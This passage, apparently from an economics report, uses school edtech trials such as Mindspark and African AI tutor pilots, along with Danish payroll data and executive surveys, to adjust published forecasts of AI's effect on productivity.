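| Middle school, Hindi | 27% | 64% | 29% |
| Primary school, mathematics | 15% | 22% | 6% |
| Primary school, Hindi | 15% | 53% | 33% |

Every row still shows an improvement, but it is much smaller than the rise in learning. In middle schools it would be even smaller if the calculation counted the time the programme took from other subjects.

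The Rajasthan version was also more cost-effective than the Delhi centres. With the two subjects combined, it produced about 43 per cent of the Delhi gain for 23 per cent of the yearly cost, or roughly twice as much learning per dollar. The laptops were in use all day, whereas the Delhi centres often ran below capacity. The schools also paid no rent and used teachers already on the payroll. The estimate assumes that laptops last five years and that a licence costs $2 per pupil, although the developer waived its fee for the trial.

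The gain per pupil fell by more than half while the gain per dollar doubled. Productivity is output relative to inputs, so a forecaster who looked only at the smaller effect size would have misjudged whether the rollout was worthwhile.

How much this matters for AI at work depends on how much the pilot cost. If a pilot saves 20 per cent of staff time but licences, training and support cost 15 per cent of pay, the net saving is 5 per cent. A leaner rollout that saves only 10 per cent of staff time but costs 3 per cent of pay has a larger net saving, 7 per cent. But if the pilot cost only 2 per cent of pay and the rollout costs 1 per cent, the same fall in time saved cuts the net saving from 18 per cent to 9. Where the tool and its support are cheap, a forecaster should therefore reduce the net gain by almost the same proportion as the time saved falls.

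### When Rajasthan cut the staff

Lab-in-charges were the largest running cost. To save money in the third year, each one covered three or four schools instead of one. Use of Mindspark fell to about half its previous level. The programme's managers saw the drop in the software's records and worked with the schools until use recovered about four months later. Use over the whole third year was about 15 per cent lower than in the second.

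The yearly gain fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi. These figures are less certain than the earlier ones because they rely on adjusting for pupils' previous scores, not on the lottery alone. Chance could explain the drop. The gain per hour on Mindspark did not fall. Muralidharan and Singh conclude that lower use explains the decline, but a 15 per cent fall in use would account for less than half of the estimated drop. The rest may be due to chance, or pupils may have paid less attention with fewer adults in the room.

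With fewer staff, cost per pupil fell by about a third, from $37 to $25, and the combined gain in the two subjects fell by about the same proportion. Gain per dollar therefore hardly changed. The earlier move of Mindspark into schools had cut costs by a much larger proportion than it cut learning.

Pupils in recent American trials of intensive tutoring at several sites also gained as much per hour as in earlier trials, but they got far fewer hours, so the total effect was smaller. If a programme keeps the same design as it grows, a forecaster can therefore estimate its total effect by multiplying the trial's gain per hour by the hours of use expected in the rollout.

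By the 2024–25 school year, Mindspark was in 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 pupils, and some versions had one lab-in-charge for every eight schools. Muralidharan and Singh suggest forecasting the effect there from pupils' hours of use. This is sensible if the gain per hour holds with so few staff.

### AI tutors are still at the pilot stage

Trials of AI tutors in three African countries have reported gains almost as large as Mindspark's in Delhi, but these trials, like the one in Delhi, were small or short.

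| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini | Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4 | Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp |
| Pupils offered it | 871 | 657 | 336 |
| Length | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 months between tests |
| When pupils used it | Half of mathematics lessons | After school | Study periods |
| Gain | 0.26 SD | 0.31 SD | 0.36 SD |

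Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the Sierra Leone trial, which covered 48 classes in 12 schools. Teachers introduced each lesson, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Google made the product and ran the trial with the organisation Fab AI, but an outside organisation wrote the tests, which removes one common source of inflated results. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or larger than Mindspark's in Delhi.

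Use was unusually high. Classes averaged about 15 hours, more than the 12 Google had asked for, and 69 per cent of pupils reached 12 hours. Google had expected much less, since voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5 per cent. Each hour added about 0.016 SD, so a rollout with only three hours of use per class would produce a gain of about 0.05 SD. To keep the full effect, schools would need a working device for every two pupils, teachers with a day's training who were willing to plan lessons around the tool, and a way to help weaker pupils, who gained less than stronger ones. In Tennessee, where pupils decided when to ask Khanmigo for help, the gain over two school years averaged about 0.06 SD a year.

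A World Bank team offered first-year senior secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, 12 sessions of 90 minutes each. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 0.31 SD on a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain was 0.24 SD on the English questions and 0.21 SD on the school's own English exam. The exam result is encouraging because the exam covered the whole year's work and Mindspark made no difference to exam results in Rajasthan. The Nigerian sessions followed the English curriculum.

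The result is fragile. Only 64 per cent of the pupils offered the sessions and half of the control group took the final test. The gain stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues allowed for the missing pupils, but it dropped to 0.16 SD without the largest school, which made up a third of the sample. The sessions also gave pupils extra time in English, so the trial does not show what Copilot would achieve in place of a lesson.

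All nine schools had computer labs, and only 52 per cent of eligible pupils volunteered. If a rollout reached the same share and did nothing for the others, the average gain in English across all first-year pupils would be about 0.12 SD. The rollout would also need reliable power and internet, and teachers to supervise after school. Power and internet often failed even during the pilot.

De Simone and colleagues scale their pilot result up rather than discounting it. Each session a pupil attended added 0.031 SD, and they extend this in a straight line over a 36-week school year. Perfect attendance at 72 sessions would then give 2.2 SD, slightly more than Bloom's claim, and 50 per cent attendance would give 1.2 SD. A similar projection would have greatly overestimated the gains in Rajasthan, where pupils gained 0.15 SD in mathematics in the first four to five months. At that rate they would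 have gained about 0.6 SD after 18 months, but the measured gain was 0.22 SD.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports the Ghana trial, which randomly assigned five schools to use the tutor Rori and six to carry on as before. Pupils using Rori borrowed a phone for two half-hour sessions a week. The tutor cost about $5 per pupil a year, and its developer, Rising Academies, also ran the schools. About a quarter of the pupils missed the final test. The statistical test treated pupils as independent, although whole schools had been randomly assigned. With only 11 schools, the result is much less certain than Henkel and colleagues imply.

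Rising Academies' schools are used to regular testing and close observation, so a rollout elsewhere would have to reproduce that supervision as well as supply phones. Researchers are checking whether this is possible. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a 24-school pilot that includes government schools and other low-cost private schools. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes plans for a trial in 45 schools with about 8,100 pupils. The larger trial would test Rori in wider use, as the Rajasthan trial did for Mindspark.

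Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed research on generative AI in education more widely. Their November 2026 review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found 52 studies with strong causal evidence among 1,686 papers. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 had a randomised or similar design, and 32 of those met that standard. An AI model did the first screening, so the researchers may have missed some qualifying studies.

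The studies are mostly poor guides to a rollout in schools. Most of the new ones took place in colleges and universities, and only five of those on tools for students were in American schools. Some found learning gains that lasted from three days to a week, but none yet shows whether gains last much longer.

### From office trials to payrolls

Trials of AI at work also tend to be small and brief, and forecasters rely on them just as heavily. The gain was about 15 per cent in the customer-service study and 40 per cent in the trial of analysts' writing tasks. If gains of that size had spread through whole jobs, they might have affected pay or the hours firms need from workers.

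Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such effects in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including office clerks, software developers, lawyers and customer-support staff. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes in both between chatbot users and similar non-users.

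Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The results were no different for daily users, people who reported large time savings, or workers at firms that encouraged AI use. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen, as in the United States, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

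Pay can stay flat while productivity rises. The effect on pay depends on two things:

effect on pay = productivity gain × share of the gain that reaches pay

An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated that chatbot users saved 3 per cent of their time on average. If half of that reached their pay, earnings would rise by 1.5 per cent, too little for the payroll data to rule out. A 15 per cent gain across the whole job would fit the data only if less than about an eighth of it reached workers' pay. That is possible over two years, but employers would have to be unusually unwilling to share the gain, because most workers in these occupations negotiate pay every year.

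In the 2026 version, 85 per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their firms may have produced more without changing anyone's hours. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. There were too few of them to raise average earnings, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

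The 3 per cent saving is far below the 27 per cent that Acemoglu averaged from trials, mostly because the trials timed single tasks and the survey covered a whole job. The American survey figures for August 2026 allow a fairer comparison. Workers spent 5.3 per cent of their hours using generative AI and saved 2.1 per cent. Without AI, the same work would have taken 7.4 per cent of their hours, so they saved about 28 per cent on it.

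By the workers' own estimates, the saving per task is about as large in ordinary offices as it was in trials, much as Mindspark's gain per hour held steady after staff were cut. But they still do only a small share of their work with AI. A forecaster who already multiplies the saving by use should not also reduce it from 27 per cent to 3, because that would count low use twice.

There are still two reasons to discount the saving somewhat. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's study did. People also start with the tasks AI does best, so the average saving per task could fall as they use it for more of their work, unless the models improve fast enough to make up for it.

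Executives report smaller productivity gains from AI than workers do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. About nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey of nearly 750 executives, found productivity gains that varied by sector. The two results are compatible if the gains are concentrated in a minority of firms, or if executives overlook small gains. An executive would find it hard to notice staff saving 2 per cent of their time.

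The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. That is several times Acemoglu's forecast and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's, although the executives were probably thinking of output per worker, not TFP. Their forecast also differs sharply from what they had just reported, and people who know a technology well have overestimated its effects before, as Zearn's staff did with their emails.

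Both sources are dated. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and the executives answered their survey between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from an American network of economists. Models have improved a great deal since then. If the gains measured in trials are spreading, the share of executives who report no impact should fall well below nine in ten in the next survey.

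## Judge how far schools resemble other institutions

Two years of chatbots left pay and hours in Danish offices almost unchanged, and reading software left scores in American classrooms almost unchanged. The likeness could be a coincidence. To use the school record in a forecast about offices, factories and hospitals, a forecaster needs an argument with three premises:

1. Technology rollouts in schools fell short of their promises for identifiable reasons: low use, missing complementary inputs, slow adaptation, tests that flattered the product, and scale-up loss.
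2. The same problems occur in other institutions.
3. AI does not remove them.

If all of this is true, forecasts that assume both wide use and savings as large as those in trials will be too high. But school trials are evidence only for the claim about schools. Whether other institutions have the same problems, and whether AI solves them, depends on the institution and the AI, and may differ between a software firm and a hospital.

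### Choosing the past cases

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that planners judge a project by its own details and so expect too much of it. They advised looking first at how similar projects had turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner picks a class of finished projects, works out the spread of their results and places the new project within it. According to figures Flyvbjerg helped to produce for the British government in 2004, a planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40 per cent to the estimate for a railway, but only 15 per cent for a road.

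AI lacks the obvious predecessors that a new railway has, so a forecaster can use different reference classes for different factors. Schools are a good source for how much people will use AI and how much of its benefit will be lost in scaling up, while electric motors are a better guide to how long firms will take to reorganise.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of the same argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate invention (new methods, such as language models) from innovation (products that use them) and from the adoption and diffusion of those products. Each stage has its own limits, so faster invention does little to speed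 up the others.

Safety is one of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether they might reoffend, to help make decisions about them. They found that most still used statistical methods several decades old. They also cite a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

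*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But this example also counts against the paper's argument, because use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. The obstacle had been a menu, and one product update removed it. In schools, a similar fix, opening Khanmigo's window by default, made no detectable difference.

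The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor who wants a second opinion only has to open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys asked different questions, and none measured hours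 of use.

Part of this disagreement is about which outcome matters. A few aggressive adopters may be enough to change the military balance or the pace of AI research. But productivity is an average over all work, so a hospital that waits ten years to adopt AI lowers that average in proportion to its size, however quickly others move. Aggressive adopters would also determine how fast productivity grows if they took customers from slow adopters.

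The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is right, and it also applies to comparisons with schools, since people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't both expect the first few years to look undramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR has since tentatively attributed most of a recent acceleration in the progress of Anthropic's models to help from AI, so self-improvement now deserves more weight than they gave it.

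### Work that people can hand over

Practising fractions takes effort now for a benefit that comes later, and many pupils avoid it unless someone makes them do it. A manager who gives a report to AI saves effort at once. Pupils also save effort when they can. In Tennessee they seldom asked Khanmigo for hints, while in the Turkish trial the most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. Low use of school software therefore comes partly from the effort it demanded, and usage figures from schools probably underestimate how much workers will use AI for tasks they can hand over whole.

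Schools and offices also differ in what counts as output. An office sells the work itself, which is like the practice answers that AI improved in the Turkish trial, and it has no equivalent of the exam.

But a worker who hands over a task still has to say what is wanted, check the result and answer for the mistakes. Many of the reasons teachers gave for ignoring software, such as a full timetable and competing programmes, have nothing to do with learning. Although American workers can hand over their tasks, they use generative AI for only about 5 per cent of their working hours.

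Cho and colleagues point out that an organisation can rewrite its targets to suit what AI does well, which gives firms another advantage over schools. The schools in Rajasthan could not rewrite the grade 8 exam, so gains in fourth-grade mathematics did not count.

### Better models, easy access and built-in help

A laptop that a Peruvian school received in 2009 was no better in 2013, whereas an AI tool can improve every few months without a new purchase. The effects of improvement can also arrive suddenly. *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a post in the management scholar Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of digital cameras, which sold to a small market until their pictures were about as good as a Polaroid's and then dominated within a couple of years. A forecaster who measured their effect a year before that point would have learned little about what came next.

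A product that improves quickly could make up for a large loss of effectiveness when it is scaled up. Mindspark kept about 40 per cent of its mathematics gain when it moved from the Delhi centres to Rajasthan's schools. A product's gain per user would have to grow by about 36 per cent a year to make up a loss of that size in three years. That is fast, but METR's pilot found a bigger jump between two Anthropic models on a single research task.

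Better models still raise productivity only where people use them. American workers save 2.1 per cent of their hours by using AI, and the tasks they use it for would otherwise take about 7.4 per cent, which is the most they could save if AI did those tasks instantly and perfectly. Any further gain would have to come from people using AI for other work. The camera example suggests that they might, since people often start using a tool for a task once it becomes good enough.

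AI also reaches office workers cheaply, since they can use it on the computers they already have. But there are limits to what one worker can change on her own. If a claim needs three signatures, a clerk who drafts it in five minutes instead of an hour still has to wait for the signatures. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find AI speeding up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already sped up those parts.

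Perhaps the most hopeful possibility is that AI will supply its own complementary inputs. It can write training material, connect databases and answer new users' questions at any hour. In Uttar Pradesh it could have done some of the lab-in-charge's job, such as choosing exercises and helping pupils with the software, but it could not have kept pupils off games, charged the tablets or found two free periods a week in the timetable.

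AI companies still send people to do this kind of work. OpenAI has engineers who work alongside customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit its models to their needs. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that adoption takes hard work. It is also more help than sellers of school software usually gave, which was a day or two of training for teachers. The price of such help will decide how small a customer can get it, since a supplier will send engineers to a multinational more readily than to a dental practice.

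### Competitors and firms made of AI

If a firm ignores a useful tool and loses its customers to rivals that use it, average productivity should eventually rise, but the process is slow. Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 review that, within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. The weak plants had evidently survived competition for years. New entrants are a greater threat than existing rivals because they have no old routines to give up. Among the factories that adopted AI, the productivity loss was concentrated in old plants.

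In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind ask when new firms made largely of AI could displace existing ones. They separate competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work with others. In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A formula that penalises weakness in either skill gives each of them 1.8 when working alone and 5 when they work as an equal team. An AI that scores 3 for both skills beats each person alone but loses to the team. Outperforming individuals on a benchmark is therefore not enough for AI to replace a firm.

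Coordination decides how large a firm can grow. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their staff lose more time to meetings and misunderstandings. In the example, output per worker is highest at this size:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

| Coordination score | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 17 |
| 0.97 (specialist coordinators) | about 57 |
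| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Competence does not appear in the equation, so a more skilled AI makes each firm more productive without changing its best size. Once AI coordinates well enough for the score to pass 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and one giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. Human teams can survive in smaller markets.

Jobs can disappear in two ways. If AI gets better at tasks inside a firm that employs both people and AI, the number of people falls steadily as the AI improves. If AI firms compete with separate human firms, no jobs are lost until AI production becomes cheaper, and then all the human firms close at once. In the example, this happens at an AI coordination score of about 0.85, well below the score at which giant firms appear.

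None of the school programmes resembles the second case, because nobody opened a rival school in which laptops replaced the staff. If AI firms become competitive, the poor use of AI inside existing organisations will matter much less, and evidence from schools will be much less relevant. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They think that current AI coordinates badly, and cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Failure rates from 2025 will soon be out of date, so the trend in these figures matters more than their level.

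A new firm would also need licences, customers who trust it and, in many sectors, public money. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. Their objection is strongest in health care and education, where governments decide which providers may open and which get paid.

### Code and proofs

Software and mathematics provide the best evidence that AI can avoid the pattern seen in schools. AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, often with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Programmers can run automatic tests on AI's code within seconds. In both fields, an AI system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the results without a teacher or manager approving each attempt.

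*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human checking as the main limit on what AI can add to growth. The limit hardly applies where checking takes almost no human effort, as with a Lean proof. Most work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a lesson. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, Mollick used AI as critics and fact-checkers on projects he ran with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They found errors and proposed fixes, but did not notice whether the whole was too long, repetitive or dull, so he had to judge that himself. The experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial also worked on projects whose standards went beyond passing the tests.

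Physical work sets another limit. EconoTimes also reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much research output could rise if AI did all the work that needs no physical activity. Output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or four-fold in chemistry and biology, where people would still have to run the experiments. The effects of the same AI would therefore vary widely even within one university.

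### Hospital records

Electronic health records are the closest parallel to school technology. In 2005 researchers at RAND, the American research organisation, estimated that the records could save more than $81 billion a year once most hospitals and doctors used them. Companies that sold such systems helped to pay for the study. A 2009 law then offered hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to adopt the systems. The share of American hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9 per cent in 2008 to 84 per cent in 2015.

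Doctors, unlike pupils with software licences, used the electronic record systems, because the law tied the money to use and hospitals required it. Yet two other RAND researchers concluded in 2013 that the predicted savings had not occurred. The 57 doctors observed in a 2016 study spent almost two hours on records and desk work for each hour with patients.

David Dranove and colleagues (2014) studied electronic medical records and costs at thousands of American hospitals, and found that the results again depended on complementary inputs. Costs rose at first almost everywhere. Three years after adoption, they had fallen at hospitals in places with plenty of skilled computer staff, but elsewhere they were still higher after six years. The hospitals chose when to adopt, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

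Hospitals' experience with electronic records therefore supports the idea that missing inputs and slow adaptation trouble other institutions too, and it shows that high use does not guarantee savings. It does not show that AI will repeat the pattern, because much of doctors' disappointment came from extra typing, which AI removes when it turns conversations into notes.

### Public offices

Government offices share many features with schools, including fixed budgets, no rivals and outputs that are hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay in replacing it has become very expensive.

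Individual officials are quicker to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot for three months, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot among its own staff over the same months and found no firm evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. So public offices seem to share schools' difficulty in turning saved time into results, but not their low use of new technology.

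### School districts that said no

Some institutions will refuse AI altogether. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted it for pupils. New York City's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announces a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the district. Los Angeles restricted AI for all its pupils for the school year, according to K-12 Dive, and a committee will recommend a policy by the end of the year. Pupils aged 13 or older there could previously use approved tools after instruction in digital citizenship.

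Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The city's policy forbids AI for work whose purpose is the pupil's own effort, but lets teachers use it to plan lessons and do paperwork, which just need to get done. A firm has no such reason to avoid using AI for its invoices, though hospitals and law firms have other reasons to restrict it, such as privacy and legal liability.

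New York also allows supervised pilots for up to 50,000 high-school pupils, with strict time limits. A mathematics class can use a coaching program called Edia for 20 minutes a week, or 12 hours over a 36-week school year. If an hour on Edia taught as much as an average hour on Khan Academy, the gain would be at most 0.06 SD.

School restrictions on AI will be hard to enforce. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that generative AI is now part of search engines, presentation software and translation tools. Los Angeles has told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries above their search results. Its ban covers school-issued devices, according to States Newsroom's *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026), so it does not stop pupils from using AI on their own phones. The restrictions will therefore reduce supervised use, the kind that raised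 scores in trials, more than total use.

Refusals can also be short. New York and Los Angeles both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May 2023, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed, according to Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. A forecaster should treat a refusal as a delay that may end and may recur, since assuming permanent zero adoption would be too pessimistic.

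### How slow sectors hold back the total

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity grows quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, as it would if AI transformed software but hardly changed schools and hospitals. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with other people's, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and sectors with slow productivity growth take a growing share of spending.

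In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 make software, where productivity grows quickly, and 60 run schools and hospitals, where it grows slowly. People want the two products in fixed proportions, so when software takes fewer workers to make, the spare workers move to schools and hospitals, and both outputs grow together.

| Productivity in the fast sector | Total output | Share of workers and spending in the fast sector |
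|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1.00 | 40% |
| 2 times | 1.25 | 25% |
| 10 times | 1.56 | 6% |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 0.7% |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement in the fast sector's productivity raises total output by 56 per cent, but the second raises it by only 6 per cent, because schools and hospitals by then account for 94 per cent of spending. As AI succeeds in software, further growth depends more on institutions like schools, so the school record matters more to a forecast for 2040 than to one for 2028.

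People do not really buy things in fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a more general formula for the ceiling, written for AI research. If computing power were unlimited, the most that the humans and AI together could produce would be:

ceiling = human labour × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, output can then reach at most 1.67 times its starting level, as in the table. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2.8 times. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the ceiling is 10 times when σ is 0 and 100 times when σ is 0.5.

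Such a ceiling rules out unlimited growth but may still allow a lot of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent of human oversight would hold back growth. With fixed proportions, output could still rise 100-fold if people moved into oversight, which would take 48 years in an economy growing by 10 per cent a year.

The ceiling also rises as AI learns more tasks, but economists disagree about how much this helps. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti, in whose model slowly improving human work holds back growth, with Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That speed depends partly on AI developers and partly on how soon hospitals, schools and offices let AI do the tasks it has learned.

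### Weighing the school record for a particular kind of work

The traits below apply to tasks, not whole sectors, because one institution can contain several kinds of work. A hospital's billing office, for example, has more in common with an insurance company than with the hospital's own wards.

| Trait | Weight of the school record | Part of the forecast it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own effort or understanding is the purpose | Higher | Use and saving | Lessons, training junior staff |
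| A worker can hand over the whole task | Lower | Use | Invoices, routine reports |
| A computer can check the result | Lower | Saving and speed of adoption | Lean proofs, code with good tests |
| Use depends on a manager changing the timetable, equipment or approval rules | Higher | Use and adaptation time | Hospital records, sessions in Uttar Pradesh |
| Individuals can start on their own with equipment they have | Lower | Use | Doctors who consult a chatbot |
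| Nobody decides what to do with the time saved | Higher | Share of the saving that becomes output | Teachers' lesson planning |
| Law, privacy or public concern can stop use | Higher | Use | New York and Los Angeles schools |
| New firms can enter and take customers | Lower | Adaptation time | Software |
| Public funding or licences keep rivals out | Higher | Adaptation time | Air traffic control |
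| The tool keeps improving after people adopt it | Lower, especially for results from early versions | Saving | AI assistants |

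## Apply the corrections to published forecasts

Two findings from schools can enter the productivity formula as multipliers. People often use a technology less than its buyers planned, which lowers the share of exposed work done with AI. Gains measured in trials often shrink in ordinary use, which lowers the saving. The substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows the effect of each. Its inputs for 2030 (exposure, diffusion, saving and labour share) give a TFP gain of 3.24 per cent:

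0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.0324

If people use AI on half as much of the exposed work, the gain is 1.62 per cent:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.0162

If the saving is also only 60 per cent as large, the gain is 0.97 per cent:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.0097

The table applies the same steps to the other forecasts. Its last column is the total divided by ten years for the 2024 papers and by six for the scenarios, which cover gains from 2024 to 2030.

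| | Published inputs | Half the use | Half the use and 60% of the saving | Points a year after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.33% | 0.20% | 0.02 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.84% | 3.42% | 2.05% | 0.21 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.72% | 0.36% | 0.22% | 0.04 |
| Substantial | 3.24% | 1.62% | 0.97% | 0.16 |
| Extreme | 14.40% | 7.20% | 4.32% | 0.72 |

Together, the two corrections multiply every forecast by 0.3, so Aghion and Bunel's forecast is still ten times Acemoglu's. The corrected extreme scenario is still above the uncorrected substantial one. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to the bank BMO.

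### How well schools support the two numbers

Half is a round number, and the evidence from schools does not support it over other figures. American schools used 16 per cent of their software licences as intended. Pupils in Delhi attended 58 per cent of their Mindspark sessions, and classes in Sierra Leone used their AI tutor for 25 per cent longer than Google had asked. AI also saves workers effort immediately, which gives them a reason to use it that pupils lack.

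The 60 per cent figure comes from Mindspark alone. It divides the mathematics gain in Rajasthan after 18 months (0.22 SD) by the gain in Delhi after 4.5 months (0.37 SD), but the two programmes differed in design as well as length. Over similar periods, the ratio is 0.4. Adjusting for Rajasthan's shorter weekly hours raises it to a little over 0.5. When Rajasthan later cut its lab staff, the gain per hour did not fall, which would justify a ratio of 1. These figures are all based on test scores for one product in one country, so they are weak evidence about how many minutes AI saves a lawyer on a contract.

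With such weak support for either number, a forecaster should look at a range. The table gives the substantial scenario's TFP gain by 2030.

| Diffusion share in 2030 | Full saving | 80% of it | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (published) | 3.24% | 2.59% | 1.94% | 1.30% |
| 30% | 2.43% | 1.94% | 1.46% | 0.97% |
| 20% | 1.62% | 1.30% | 0.97% | 0.65% |
| 10% (no rise since mid-2026) | 0.81% | 0.65% | 0.49% | 0.32% |

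American workers' own reports suggest that the lower right of this table is too pessimistic. With a diffusion share of 20 per cent, people would use AI for 6 per cent of the economy's work in 2030, but workers said they already used it for 5.3 per cent of their hours in August 2026. They also reported saving 0.40 hours per hour of use, or 0.33 on the log scale, compared with the corrected saving of 0.27 for 2030. If firms turned all the reported time savings into output, TFP would already be about 1.3 per cent higher (2.1 per cent of hours × the 60 per cent labour share), more than the 0.97 per cent in the corrected scenario for 2030.

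The workers' figures may be too high. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured gains at American firms lag behind the gains executives perceive. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of the economy's work in mid-2026 at only 1.4 per cent. If surveys overstate that share by the same factor in 2030 as in 2026, the corrected scenario would correspond to workers using AI for about 23 per cent of their hours, which is hardly pessimistic.

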